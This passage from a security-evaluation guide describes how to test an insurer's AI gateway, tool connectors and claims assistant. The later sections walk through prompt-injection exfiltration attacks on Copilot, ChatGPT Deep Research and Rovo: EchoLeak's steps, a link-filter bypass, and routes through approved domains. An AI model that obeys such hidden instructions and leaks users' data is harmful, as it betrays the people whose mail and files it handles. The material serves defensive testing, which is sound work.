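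Configuration files show where the insurer meant to put its secrets, but a running gateway can copy them elsewhere. On the staging copy, the evaluator gives every credential a unique fake value and sends ordinary requests, requests that fail and requests that trigger the gateway's content checks. The evaluator then searches for those values in environment variables, files, the database, logs and monitoring tools.

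This search can find faults that nobody has reported. In March, LiteLLM disclosed that callers' keys could appear in plain text in the spending logs if a custom content check returned the whole request. The keys could also reach monitoring tools, so people without access to the gateway could read them.

Microsoft recommends a managed secret store, which would have left less for the program in its LiteLLM case to find. But the gateway must still fetch each key from the store, and an intruder who can run commands as the gateway can usually fetch them too. The store still helps because it can log each fetch and refuse requests for other applications' secrets. The evaluator should test both the logging and the refusals from inside the staging container.

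### Testing the database account and routing changes

The evaluator logs in with the gateway's database password and lists every table that the account can read or change, then tries to open other databases on the same server and to create a new account. Both attempts should fail. The gateway has to read its own key tables, so no permission setting can hide them from an intruder who controls it, and the evaluator should check what they contain. A hash is enough for the gateway to recognise a virtual key when a caller presents it, and a thief can't easily recover a long random key from its hash. The gateway has to be able to recover provider keys, so it matters where the salt key that decrypts them is stored.

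The evaluator also tries to log in to the database with its password from an office computer. A network restriction should block the connection, but it would not have stopped the attackers in Microsoft's case, who connected from the gateway itself.

To test routing, the evaluator uses the staging admin key to point one model at a test server. The log should show who made the change, when, and both the old and new addresses. If administrators share the admin key, the log can't show which of them made the change, so each administrator needs a separate account. The evaluator then makes the same change directly in the database, because an intruder with the database password could bypass the administrative interface and its log. The insurer can detect such changes by regularly comparing the active routes with an approved copy stored outside the gateway. An intruder who can run commands may also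 be able to delete local logs, so the gateway should send its logs to a system where the gateway's account can't erase anything.

### Testing how updates arrive

The evaluator asks the insurer's team to rebuild the gateway's container twice, a few days apart, without changing any settings, and compares the packages inside. If a package has changed, the team hasn't pinned it. A pin should include the package's hash as well as its version, and the team should choose a container image by its hash instead of a tag such as "latest".

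| Check | March: uploaded directly to PyPI | October: built by the official process |
|---|---|---|
| Staying on an approved version and hash | Would have prevented it | Would have prevented it |
| Comparing the package with the official source code | Would have exposed it | Would have exposed it, since the code came from another repository |
| Checking the signature on the container image | Irrelevant, since the image was clean | Would have passed |
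| Waiting a week before updating | Would have prevented it | Would have prevented it |

LiteLLM's developers replaced their signing key on 23 October, and since November they have used signatures that don't depend on a stored key. The evaluator should check that the insurer's tools no longer trust the old key. The new method makes it harder for an attacker to steal the ability to sign, but one who controls the official release process could presumably still get a valid signature.

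A waiting period also delays urgent fixes. A week is reasonable for routine updates, because PyPI removed both malicious releases within hours. When an update fixes a flaw that attackers are already using, the team should shorten the wait and first run the new version on the staging copy, with fake secrets and outgoing connections blocked. An attempt to contact an unfamiliar domain is a good reason to stop the update. Malware can stay inactive during a short trial, so a clean result is weak evidence of safety.

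The computers that build the container need the same checks. They install packages that no one has tested yet, and a malicious package could steal the publishing tokens and cloud keys stored on those computers. The build should run without production credentials.

### Timing the replacement of every key

If someone steals the gateway's secrets, the insurer has to replace all of them, and a drill tests whether it can. The evaluator rehearses on the staging copy, agrees on a quiet hour with the owners of the live system, and then announces that the gateway's settings file has leaked. The engineer who built the gateway may watch but not help. The evaluator times the replacement of each credential until the old value no longer works, and confirms this by trying it.

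Before replacing any keys, the team moves to a clean copy of the gateway, because malware like that in the RAGFlow case could capture the new ones. It replaces the admin key before the virtual keys so that the thief can't create more virtual keys, then lists all virtual keys and deletes any that no one recognises. If the provider allows two active keys, the team can avoid an interruption by switching to the new one before revoking the old one. Replacing the salt key requires re-encrypting the stored provider keys, so the team needs written steps for it.

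Suppose the insurer's first drill goes like this:

| Credential | Time until the old value failed | Main cause of delay |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's API key | 18 minutes | Only one manager could log in to the provider's account |
| Admin key | 35 minutes | The gateway had to restart |
| Portal's virtual key | 42 minutes | The team waited for the new admin key |
| Database password | 55 minutes | A forgotten reporting program also used it |
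| Model server's API key | Still worked after four hours | It was not on the team's list |

The insurer fails this drill because of the last row, no matter how fast the others were. LiteLLM's company made the same kind of mistake in May, when it responded quickly but missed one key. A checklist generated from the map would help, with a named person who tries each old key and signs off on it.

Replacing the provider's key in 18 minutes would have been fast enough against the October attacker, who took hours to start testing credentials, but not against the thief who tried hrbrmstr's fake keys within ten seconds. The insurer therefore still needs a spending cap at the provider. The team should repeat the drill after fixing the delays and whenever the gateway gets a new credential.

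### Deciding whether a gateway is worth the risk

Without a gateway, the insurer's portal would itself hold the keys for the model server and the provider. The virtual key, the admin key and the database password would disappear, leaving 9 credentials on the map instead of 12, and the number of interfaces would fall from 9 to 6. The insurer would also have one fewer complicated program to update. A company with a single AI application would find it hard to justify a gateway on security grounds alone, though it may want one for automatic fallback.

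Both the benefits and the risks of a gateway grow as the company adds applications. Without one, ten applications would need ten copies of a provider key or ten separate keys, probably in ten settings files maintained by different teams. Each team would also have to build its own limits and logs. With a gateway, an administrator can cut off one application by deleting its virtual key, and anyone who steals that key gets only a limited budget, not the provider account. But an attacker who breaks into the gateway gets the provider account and the prompts of all ten applications.

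The insurer can reduce that concentration by running a separate gateway for claims, with its own database, admin key and provider key. A break-in at the marketing department's gateway would then not expose claim documents. This doubles the number of gateways to patch, so it makes sense only if the insurer can already update one within days and replace all its keys within about an hour.

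## Testing the permissions given to connectors and tools

A connector can show people data they have no right to see even if nobody has stolen a key. The evaluator therefore also tests what each of the insurer's connectors is allowed to do, on whose behalf, and how long its access lasts after someone withdraws permission.

### Service accounts and delegated access

A connector can get access to another system in two ways. It can log in with its own service account, in which case it uses the same account for every user's requests. Or a user can delegate access by approving the connector, which then receives a token that allows it to do some of what that user may do. Dissanayaka (2026), in *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization*, treats such a token as authority that the connector borrows for a narrow purpose and a limited time, and that the user can revoke.

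Service accounts suit work that happens without a user, such as the indexer's overnight copying. Delegated access suits a handler's questions, because the mail system can apply that handler's rights and record the handler's name. An OAuth token doesn't guarantee delegated access. The insurer's mail connector has one, but an administrator approved it for every mailbox in the claims department, so it works like a service account.

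### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program with broad permissions that acts for someone with narrower ones. Suppose a claims clerk may read 400 claim files, but the account that indexes files for the assistant can read 50,000. If the assistant answers from the index without checking the clerk's permissions, the clerk can get passages from any of the 50,000 files. This can happen without an attack, and the document store's log looks normal because it shows only the indexer reading the files.

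The assistant's effective access (E) should include only what the user may do (U), the application has permission to do (A), and the resource allows (R), so E = U ∩ A ∩ R. Suppose the clerk may open 400 files and the application may open 50,000, including those 400. If the document store closes 10 of the clerk's files to all AI features because of a lawsuit, E contains 390 files. A system that ignored U would give the clerk other people's files through the assistant, and one that ignored A would let a connector approved only for reading delete whatever the clerk may delete.

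The system has to check a user's permissions when they search. Reducing the permissions of the indexer's account would not solve the problem, because the index has to contain every file that any handler might need. The insurer could copy each file's permission list into the index, which is fast, but a clerk who loses access to a file could still retrieve it until the next copy. Checking permissions in the document store during each search is slower but current.

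With either method, the index should remove forbidden files before it ranks passages. The clerk is allowed to read only 0.8% of the files, so if the portal picked the ten best passages first and then dropped the forbidden ones, a broad question might leave none. A frustrated developer might then loosen the filter.

### How MCP connects a model to tools

The insurer could write its own connectors, but many companies now use MCP. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of MCP development kits, four times as many as at the start of the year. Automated builds probably account for many of these downloads.

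The client is the part of an AI application that sends requests to an MCP server. A local server runs on the same machine as the client. MCP was originally designed for this arrangement, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, the industry body that now hosts the protocol. A remote server runs elsewhere and receives requests over the web.

A local Model Context Protocol server usually takes its credentials from its environment instead of asking a user to log in. The protocol's *Security Best Practices* warns that such a server runs with the same privileges as the client. A handler who installs one may therefore give a stranger's code access to everything the handler can open. The evaluator should list the local servers on staff laptops, read the full command that starts each one, and check whether a sandbox limits the files and networks it can reach.

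Remote servers can use the protocol's authorization rules, but these are optional, so the evaluator first checks whether a server has any. The version in force is dated 28 July 2026, and the Model Context Protocol's blog lists no later one. Suppose the insurer's mail team runs a remote MCP server, and a handler searches for mail through the portal for the first time. Under the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), the following happens:

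1. The portal's client sends a request without a token. The MCP server refuses it with a 401 code and points to a document about itself. It should also list the scopes, or named permissions, that the request needs.
2. The document names the authorization server, the system that logs users in and issues tokens. The client looks up how to contact it and records its identity.
3. The client identifies itself, either with an ID that the two sides arranged earlier or with the web address of a document that describes the client.
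4. The client invents a random secret and sends the handler's browser to the authorization server with a hash of that secret, the scopes it wants and the address of the MCP server it wants to use.
5. The handler logs in and approves. The authorization server returns a one-time code, usually with its own identity, which the client compares with the one it recorded.
6. The client exchanges the code and the original secret for an access token. A thief who intercepted only the code could not do this. The client may also get a refresh token, which it can use to obtain new access tokens without asking the handler again.
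7. The client sends the access token with every request. The MCP server checks that the token is valid, covers the operation and has the right audience, meaning that the authorization server issued it for this MCP server and no other.

If the token is valid but doesn't cover the operation, the server should return a 403 code and list the missing scopes. The client can then request more scopes from the handler through the protocol's step-up authorization.

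The MCP server must not forward the handler's token to the mail system behind it. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires a separate token for that connection. Separate tokens keep one stolen token from working everywhere, but they can bring back the confused deputy problem. If the separate token belongs to a service account for all the department's mailboxes, requests to the mail system no longer identify the handler. The MCP server must then check the handler's rights itself, and a server that follows every step above could still fail to do so. *Security Best Practices* lists trusting a token's scopes without further checks as a common mistake.

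It also describes a confused deputy problem in the approval step. Some MCP servers connect clients to an outside service and use the same identity there for every client. After a user approves that identity once, the outside service may store a cookie in the user's browser and skip the approval page next time. An attacker can register a new client with the MCP server and send the user a link. If the user clicks it, the cookie causes the outside service to skip the approval page, and the resulting authorization code goes to the attacker. The MCP server should therefore require the user to approve each client separately. To test this, the evaluator approves one test client, registers another, and checks that a new approval page appears.

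### What the revisions changed

The evaluator will find servers built to older versions of MCP, which lack some of these protections. The protocol gained its authorization framework in March 2025 (Model Context Protocol, *Key Changes*, 2025). According to Parecki (2025), who helps write the OAuth standards, the June 2025 revision moved logins and token issuing from the MCP server to a separate authorization server and made clients name the server they want a token for. The November revision added a way to request extra scopes as needed (Model Context Protocol, 2025). Dissanayaka says the same revision made the secret in step 4 compulsory.

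The Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists the comparison in step 5 among the July 2026 additions. The comparison counters an attack in which a hostile authorization server tricks a client into handing over an authorization code from an honest one. The protection is incomplete because authorization servers are only encouraged to send their identity, and a client may proceed without it unless the server has advertised that it sends it. The revision also forbids clients from using one authorization server's credentials with another.

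Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, points out that none of these ideas are new to OAuth, so someone who has tested ordinary web logins can test most of this without learning much about AI. Servers that follow the July version must list the protocol versions they support on request, so the evaluator can query each server.

### The Drift theft of August 2025

Drift is an AI chat assistant from Salesloft, a sales software company. Many companies had connected it to Salesforce, where they kept customer records and support cases. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a report from Google's threat-intelligence group, describes how attackers used stolen Drift tokens to access those companies' Salesforce accounts from 8 August until at least 18 August.

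The attackers counted the records of each type, then exported large amounts of data, including user details and support cases. They then searched the data for passwords, AWS keys and access tokens for Snowflake, a data-storage service. They deleted their query jobs, but this did not affect the logs. On 20 August, 12 days after the first known access, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's tokens.

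Eight days later, Google reported that the attackers had also taken tokens for Drift's email connection and used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. It advised customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as possibly stolen, so companies that had checked only Salesforce had to check their other Drift connections too.

Google's group told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. One confirmed victim, the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, said the attackers took the text fields of its support cases. Customers sometimes paste passwords into these fields, so a connector that reads support cases may also read credentials that aren't listed in any inventory.

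### The Klue theft of June 2026

A similar theft began at Klue, which sells information about business competitors and connects to its customers' sales systems. The attackers got in with a credential Klue had created for a prototype and never removed, according to Datadog Security Labs, which drew partly on an account by Huntress, a security company among the victims. Help Net Security's *Klue breach lead to Salesforce data theft, Huntress affected* reports that the attackers then changed Klue's code to collect customers' OAuth tokens. The tokens were for nine services, including Salesforce, SharePoint, Google Drive and Slack.

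The *Cybersecurity Alert* from FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms, says that more than a dozen organisations confirmed they were affected, several of them security companies. Klue noticed the intrusion on 12 June, about a day after it began, but the attackers still exported customer records in bulk. *Klue Confirms Breach Exposed CRM Data Across Integrations* (Millward, 2026) reports that Klue informed its customers directly at first and did not explain the breach publicly until a week later. A company that had lost track of its connection to Klue could easily have missed the warning.

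Some of MCP's protections would have done little in either case. The attackers used the Salesforce tokens at Salesforce, so the tokens would have passed an audience check. Short-lived access tokens would not have stopped the Drift attackers for long, because the attackers also had refresh tokens. Narrower permissions would have reduced the access each token gave. Salesforce could also have refused tokens used from outside the vendor's network, though an intruder working through the vendor's servers might have evaded this check.

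### Listing grants and comparing them with use

The insurer's purchase records will not list every connector. In April 2026, the web-hosting company Vercel disclosed a breach that started at Context.ai, a small AI tool that one of its employees used (Vercel, 2026). The attacker took over the employee's Google account, moved into Vercel's internal systems and read customers' stored settings, some of which contained credentials. According to Context.ai, Vercel was not a customer. At least one Vercel employee had signed up with a work account and chosen "Allow All", and Vercel's settings appear to have allowed that access.

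The evaluator exports the list of approved applications from the mail system, the document store and the company's login system, including those that employees approved themselves. For each application, the list should show who approved it, whose data it covers, what it may do, when it was last active, and which employee is responsible for it. The evaluator also creates a harmless test application that requests access to all mail, and tries to approve it from an ordinary employee's account. The login system should refuse the request or send it to an administrator.

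The next step is to compare each permission with the logs. Suppose 90 days of the insurer's logs show this:

| Grant | What it allows | What the logs show | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indexer's reading account | Read 50,000 claim files | Read all of them | Keep, but recheck users' rights at each search |
| Indexer's writing account | Change passages and the index's settings | Changed only passages | Remove the right to change settings |
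| Portal's mail connector | Read 60 mailboxes | Read 22 of them | Replace with a token for each handler |
| Scheduling tool that one handler approved | Read and send the handler's mail | Nothing | Revoke |

An unused permission may still be needed for a yearly task, so the evaluator asks the owner before anyone removes it. A permission in regular use may also be wrong. For example, some of those 22 mailboxes may belong to managers whose mail the assistant should never have shown to clerks.

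### Checking a token's lifetime and audience

The evaluator obtains tokens for a test account and tries to misuse them. The document server should return a 401 code if the evaluator sends it an expired access token or a valid token for the mail server. An attempt to change a file on the staging copy with a read-only token should return a 403 code.

Desktop applications and other clients that can't store a secret securely should get a new refresh token each time they use the old one. The evaluator uses a refresh token twice to confirm that the second attempt fails. The evaluator also searches the logs for test tokens to see whether anyone who reads those logs could copy a working one.

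Tokens can have wider scopes than anyone chose. If an MCP server doesn't say which scopes a first request needs, the client asks for every scope on the server's published list. That list should therefore contain only basic permissions, but *Security Best Practices* names publishing every possible scope as a common mistake. Scopes also accumulate, because a client that needs an extra scope should request it together with all its earlier ones. The evaluator should inspect tokens on the first day and again after a week of ordinary work.

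### Trying to reach another user's data

This test needs two clerk accounts with no files in common, each with a file containing a unique made-up phrase. Signed in as one clerk, the evaluator tries to find the other's phrase through the assistant, then by calling the search and file tools directly. The direct calls matter because the model may refuse to show a file that the tool would return, and someone's prompts or text hidden in an email could get around that refusal.

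The evaluator tries to reach the same file by giving its number, searching for the phrase, and asking for a summary of recent claims. At the insurer, opening the file by number fails because the document store checks the clerk's rights, but the search succeeds because the index doesn't check them.

MCP servers need another check because the July version has no sessions. A server that must keep information between requests gives the client a handle, such as the number of an unfinished task. The evaluator copies a handle from one clerk's conversation into the other's. If the server continues the first clerk's task, it is wrongly accepting the handle as proof of identity.

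### Revoking a token and timing the result

Revoking a connector's permission may not end its access immediately. Suppose an access token lasts 60 minutes and the evaluator revokes the mail connector's grant eight minutes after the token is issued. If the MCP server checks only the token's signature and expiry time, the connector can keep reading mail for another 52 minutes. Five-minute tokens would cut the longest delay to five minutes but require 12 times as many renewals. The MCP server could instead check each incoming token with the authorization server, but this would add a small delay to every request, and mail searches would fail whenever the authorization server was down.

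The evaluator separately times three events: revoking the connector's grant, disabling a clerk's account, and removing a clerk's right to one file. After each, a script repeats a harmless request every minute until it fails. Removing a right may take the longest to take effect. If the index copies permission lists only at night, a clerk who loses access at 10:00 could still search the file that afternoon. The drill should also include the outside vendor, since a customer of Drift or Klue needed to be able to cut the connection itself without waiting for the vendor.

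### What narrow permissions cost

Narrow permissions take more work to set up and maintain. If the insurer's 60 handlers each approve five connectors, there are 300 grants to manage instead of five service accounts. Any grant can expire or break, and when one does, someone has to help the handler reconnect.

Approval requests also interrupt people. If each of the 60 handlers got eight a day and spent 20 seconds on each, together they would lose two hours and 40 minutes a day, and they would probably soon approve requests without reading them. Dissanayaka warns that an agent may act hundreds of calls after the user's only approval, in ways the user never imagined, and that asking again helps little if the user approves without reading. MCP's guidance therefore suggests combining scopes that are commonly used together into one request. If that reduced the requests to two a day per handler,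 the lost time would fall to 40 minutes.

Central approval removes most of these consent prompts. The Model Context Protocol's maintainers call repeated prompts one of the biggest difficulties for companies, and now offer an extension that lets a company's login system decide which servers each employee can use. Employees log in once and don't have to approve anything. An administrator's mistake then affects every employee covered by the policy, so the evaluator should repeat the cross-user tests with an account from another department.

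The insurer can reasonably approve narrow read permissions centrally and ask handlers for approval only before the assistant sends, changes or deletes something. Nobody is there to give approval overnight, so overnight jobs can use a service account that cannot send, change or delete anything outside the job's own workspace.

Rechecking each clerk's rights when the assistant searches the index would not add any approval requests. The insurer would only have to do some programming and accept slightly slower searches.

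## Testing how outside content enters prompts and how data gets out

Narrow connector permissions limit which files the assistant can open for a claims handler, but an outsider can still write text that leads the assistant to send those files out. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, names the three conditions for such a leak: access to private data, exposure to hostile text, and a way to send data out. The insurer's assistant needs private data to do its job, so the evaluator works on the other two. Because nothing inside the prompt reliably separates instructions from documents, the evaluator treats prompt injection as a data-flow fault and tests how outside text enters the prompt and how company data can leave the system.

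### Where outside text gets in

The evaluator lists every source that can add text to a prompt and who can write to each:

- **Mail:** anyone who knows a handler's address.
- **Documents:** roofers, garages and policyholders, whose invoices and letters go into the document store and then into the index.
- **Web pages:** anyone with a website, if the assistant has a search tool.
- **Tools:** whoever runs an MCP server, and anyone who can write in the system it reads. Yang and colleagues list "rug pulls" among the attacks on these servers, in which the owner changes a tool after the customer has approved it. The evaluator can store a hash of each approved description and compare it later.
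- **Links to the assistant itself:** some assistants accept a question as part of a web address, so whoever writes the link writes the prompt.

Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes an attack through such a link on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions from their mail, files and chats. The attack combined the link with two ordinary web flaws, and one click could expose emails, meeting details, files and one-time login codes. The Next Web notes that filters for suspicious links were unlikely to flag the link because it led to a real microsoft.com address.

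### EchoLeak

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) was an earlier attack on the same assistant, and it didn't need a click. In the account that Willison was commenting on, Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, explains how his team at Aim Labs combined several ordinary features:

1. The researchers sent an employee one long email. Copilot's search looks for passages related to the question, so the email had many sections, each headed with a different staff topic, such as leave of absence, and each repeating the same instructions.
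2. Microsoft's filter checked incoming text for prompt injection. The email read like a request to the employee and never mentioned AI, so the filter let it through.
3. When the employee asked Copilot an ordinary question, the search put the email into the prompt alongside internal material. The instructions told the model to take the most sensitive item there and add it to a web address.
4. Copilot removed outside links from its answers, but it recognised only the usual way of writing them in Markdown, a simple text-formatting language. Another way, which puts the address on a separate line, got through.
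5. The address was for an image. Browsers load images automatically, so the employee did not have to click anything.
6. The page accepted images only from approved domains. One of these belonged to Microsoft Teams and had a service that would fetch any address it received. The browser called Teams, and Teams called the researchers' server with the data in the address.

The attacker could obtain anything in the model's context, including the chat history, passages from the employee's mailbox, files and Teams chats, and details such as the organisation's name. The email also instructed its "recipient" not to mention it, giving compliance as the reason, so Copilot's answer did not cite it.

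Aim Labs reported the attack in January 2025. Reddy and Gujral (2025) write in *EchoLeak* that Microsoft deployed a fix on its own servers in May, before the public announcement on 11 June. Customers did not have to install anything, and Ravia knows of no administrator setting that would have stopped the attack earlier. Reddy and Gujral say Copilot now strips embedded images and the second kind of link from outside content.

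Microsoft said it had found no use of EchoLeak against customers. The attack worked on a real product, but the only known leaks were the researchers' own. Willison had already seen the same basic pattern in a dozen products. Ravia considers this case new because the employee did not have to point the assistant at the hostile text and the attacker could take almost any kind of data. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) records that Microsoft scored the flaw's severity 9.3 and NVD scored it 7.5. A company that treats only scores above 9 as urgent would have treated the flaw as urgent under Microsoft's score but not under NVD's.

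### ReLeak, eighteen months later

The same research team, now called Cato AI Labs, published three more attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot on 3 December 2026. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) presents them as a sequel to EchoLeak. As with EchoLeak, the attacker only has to send an email. The email can stay unread until the employee asks Copilot for something and Copilot's search retrieves it.

The three ReLeak attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot each send data out by a different route, through an image address, a link to a saved file, or code. Microsoft fixed them on 17 September, 11 November and 15 November, and the researchers know of no real-world use of them, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026). AIAIAI.FYI also reports that a documented block on outgoing traffic from a sandbox failed, presumably in the attack that used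 code.

According to Nexo Causal's *ReLeak* (2026), the image route went through Bing. Bing was already on the list of approved image domains that Ravia published in 2025. Closing the Teams route evidently did not make the other domains on the list safe. An evaluator who finds that one approved domain forwards data should test all the others before accepting a fix.

Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, quotes the researchers' conclusion that "too little progress has been made". The researchers have a commercial interest in this conclusion because they sell protection against such attacks, but three working attack routes in a product that Microsoft had already repaired are good evidence for it.

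### Where data gets out

These cases suggest most of the routes by which data can leave, and the evaluator should test each of them. The evaluator should also test logs, because they can carry prompts to people and companies that the handler never contacted.

| Way out | What sets it off | What to check at the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Image in an answer | The handler's browser | Whether the portal loads images from any outside address |
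| Link in an answer | The handler's click | Whether the model can write the address itself |
| Tool call | The assistant | Whether a search, an email or a web request can carry data to an outsider |
| Saved file | Someone opening or sharing it | Whether the file contains outside links, and who can open it |
| Code written by the model | The sandbox that runs it | Whether the sandbox can connect to anything |
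| Log or trace | The application, or someone viewing the record | Whether it goes to another company, and whether the viewer loads images |

The insurer's network monitoring may not detect data leaving. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes ShadowLeak, an attack in which a hidden instruction in an email made ChatGPT's Deep Research tool search a Gmail inbox and visit a web address containing what it found. The attack worked every time in the researchers' repeated tests. The visit came from the provider's side, so the user's browser and the company's monitoring software could have missed it. The evaluator therefore counts leaks at the callback server where the data arrives and does not rely on the insurer's firewall log.

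An administrator's setting can also cover less than its name suggests. PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* describes how an injected instruction made Rovo, Atlassian's workplace assistant, leak support tickets and internal documents despite an organisation-wide control on web search. The evaluator should switch off each feature at the insurer that has such a setting, then try to use it.

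### Defences and their limits

Filtering is the easiest defence to add, but claims mail is full of genuine instructions, such as "please send the payment to the account below". EchoLeak passed Microsoft's filter because it looked like a genuine instruction. A stricter filter blocks more attacks but also more genuine customer emails. If the claims department gets 5,000 emails a day and the filter wrongly blocks 1% of them, someone has to recover 50 emails every day.

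Reddy and Gujral suggest marking outside text with tags and telling the model never to follow commands inside them. The model still reads the tags and the text as one sequence, so calling this a hard separation, as they do, overstates it. Marking works better when ordinary code acts on it. The portal can identify which passages came from outside senders. Once one of them enters a prompt, the portal could disable images, outside links and outgoing mail for the rest of the conversation, whatever the model writes. But almost every claim involves outside mail, so handlers would lose those functions most of the time.

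A stronger design separates the model that reads untrusted text from the part that acts, as CaMeL does. The insurer could build a small version for invoices, in which a model with no tools reads the invoice and returns only a date, an amount and an invoice number. Ordinary code checks that each is the right kind of value before anything else uses it. But if a developer later adds a free-text "notes" field that a second model reads, a dishonest roofer can send instructions through it. The design suits forms much better than letters, where the handler wants to know what the customer is asking for.

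Blocking the ways data can leave is usually the best use of effort, because a program can do it without judging what a text means. EchoLeak shows the common mistake of searching the model's answer for known kinds of link and missing one. The portal could instead show answers as plain text and build its own links from claim numbers, so it wouldn't need to load outside images. This doesn't cover tool calls or sandboxes, which need their own limits on where they can connect.

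Asking the handler for approval helps only if there is an action to approve, and EchoLeak's image loaded without one. For outgoing mail, the approval screen should show the recipient and the full message, including attachments and complete web addresses. The handler may still miss a policy number disguised inside a long web address, so the portal should block unfamiliar web addresses before asking for approval.

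### Why a filter's score overstates its protection

A vendor typically tests a filter on a fixed collection of known attacks. An attacker can change the wording after each failure, and may be able to buy the same filter and practise on it. If a filter stops 99% of attempts, an attacker who sends 100 different versions has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of getting at least one through, assuming each version passes or fails independently. An attacker who learns from failures should do better.

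Known attacks may also be a poor sample of future ones. Ravia blames the failure of Microsoft's filter partly on a shortage of good training data, since an injection can be on any topic and in any tone or language. His team also altered a text by swapping characters and adding random ones. They expected a model to still understand it, but its similarity to the original fell as low as 0.7, less than the similarity between two unrelated topics. A filter that compares incoming mail with stored attacks could therefore miss a lightly altered copy of one of them.

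In the tests that Zhou and colleagues cite, adaptive attacks often succeeded more than 90% of the time against defences whose original tests had mostly reported success rates near zero. Newer models are still vulnerable. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark built on long office tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio, reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including Gemini 4 Carbon, which Google released to selected users in October 2026. PromptArmor, which sells AI security services, says no other known benchmark has succeeded against that model, which would mean that all the others give it a perfect score.

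### Copies of prompts inside the company

A prompt can contain passages from a confidential claim, and the systems that record prompts rarely include the claim's access permissions. A developer who can't open the claim in the document store may be able to find the same passage by searching a log. The evaluator needs to find these copies even if no outsider attacks the assistant.

Application logs record events and errors, sometimes with the text that caused them. Traces record each step of a request, so they often include the retrieved passages and tool results as well as the final answer. The gateway may keep its own record of the same prompt, and backups copy all of these. Suppose the evaluator finds the following at the insurer:

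| Copy | Who can read it | Kept for | Possible life including backups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portal's conversation history | The handler and 3 administrators | 365 days | 400 days |
| Application log | 25 developers | 30 days | 65 days |
| Traces | 25 developers and an outside tracing company | 90 days | 125 days, plus the tracing company's backups |
| Gateway's request log | 4 administrators | 60 days | 95 days |

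The last column adds 35 days because the insurer keeps each backup for that long, and a backup made just before a log entry expires can still contain the entry. Deleting a conversation in the portal might not affect the other three copies, though handlers may assume the conversation is gone.

To check the table, the evaluator sends prompts containing a unique made-up phrase, one of them in a request that fails, and searches each system for the phrase. The evaluator should search from ordinary staff accounts as well as an administrator's to learn who can read it. The evaluator then deletes the conversation and searches again the next day, after each retention period ends, and in a restored backup. The searches should include error reports, exported spreadsheets and old test databases, which are easy to forget.

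Removing all prompt text from logs would make a leak harder to investigate. A reasonable compromise is to keep the time, user, model, and the identifiers of every document and email in the prompt, but not their text. An investigator with the right permissions could then open the originals. If developers need the full text to fix a fault, the insurer can record it for a short period where few people can open it.

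Stored text can also enter a new prompt later. If someone asks an AI tool to summarise yesterday's errors, a hostile email in the log becomes part of the tool's prompt, and the tool may be running with an engineer's permissions. The evaluator should list any such tool among the places where outside text enters prompts.

### Running the leak test

Yang and colleagues test deployed assistants through conversation alone and use canary tokens to confirm that a leak happened. The insurer's evaluator can see more than an outsider and should use this to find where each attempt stopped.

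1. On the staging copy, plant invented records in the mailbox, the index, the claims database and an earlier conversation. Give each a different code, so that a leaked code identifies its source.
2. Write harmless instructions that ask the assistant to send one of those codes to the callback server. Phrase some as requests to a human reader, as in EchoLeak, and vary the topic and language.
3. Put the instructions into every source of outside text and aim them at every exit. Five sources and six exits make 30 combinations.
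4. Sign in as a handler and ask ordinary questions. Include questions that do not mention the planted email.
5. Record whether the instructions reached the prompt, whether the model followed them, and whether a code got out. Look for codes at the callback server, in outgoing mail, in saved files and in logs, including reversed or otherwise encoded versions.
6. Give a tester the results and a fixed number of further attempts, such as 200, to get past whatever stopped the first ones.
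7. Repeat the test after any change to the model, the standing instructions, the search or the tools.

Step 5 prevents a false sense of safety. Suppose the evaluator runs 100 trials. The instructions reach the prompt in 60, the model follows them in 12 of those, and a code gets out in 3. The overall leak rate of 3% is the product of three separate rates (60% × 20% × 25%). If the attacker writes a better email that always reaches the prompt, and the other rates stay the same, the leak rate rises to 5%. A trial in which the search never found the email gives no evidence of whether the model would have followed it.

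The evaluator should also test the exits independently of the model's behaviour. To do this, the evaluator replaces the model on the staging copy with a small program that always produces the forbidden output: every form of link and image, addresses on each approved domain, and requests to each tool. If nothing reaches the callback server, the controls on the exits are blocking this output without relying on the model. If something does, the insurer is relying on the model not to produce it, and a new wording or a model update could change that.

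When the evaluator uses another model to write attacks or judge answers, that model also reads untrusted text, so it should have no access to real data, and the evaluator should use a simple search for the planted codes to determine whether a leak occurred.

### What zero leaks means

If the evaluator runs 100 trials of one combination and no code gets out, the true leak rate could still be above zero. If that rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no leaks in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. With a rate of 3% and 100 trials, this is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 0.05, so such a system would pass the test about once in 20 attempts.

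The usual way to report this is to give the highest rate p that the result can't rule out at 95% confidence, found by setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05. This gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n for large n.

| Trials with no leaks | Highest leak rate still consistent with the result, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

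An attacker can try many times, so a 3% chance of a leak per prompt can still make a leak likely. If hostile text reached 100 prompts and each had an independent 3% chance of a leak, the chance of at least one leak would be about 95%.

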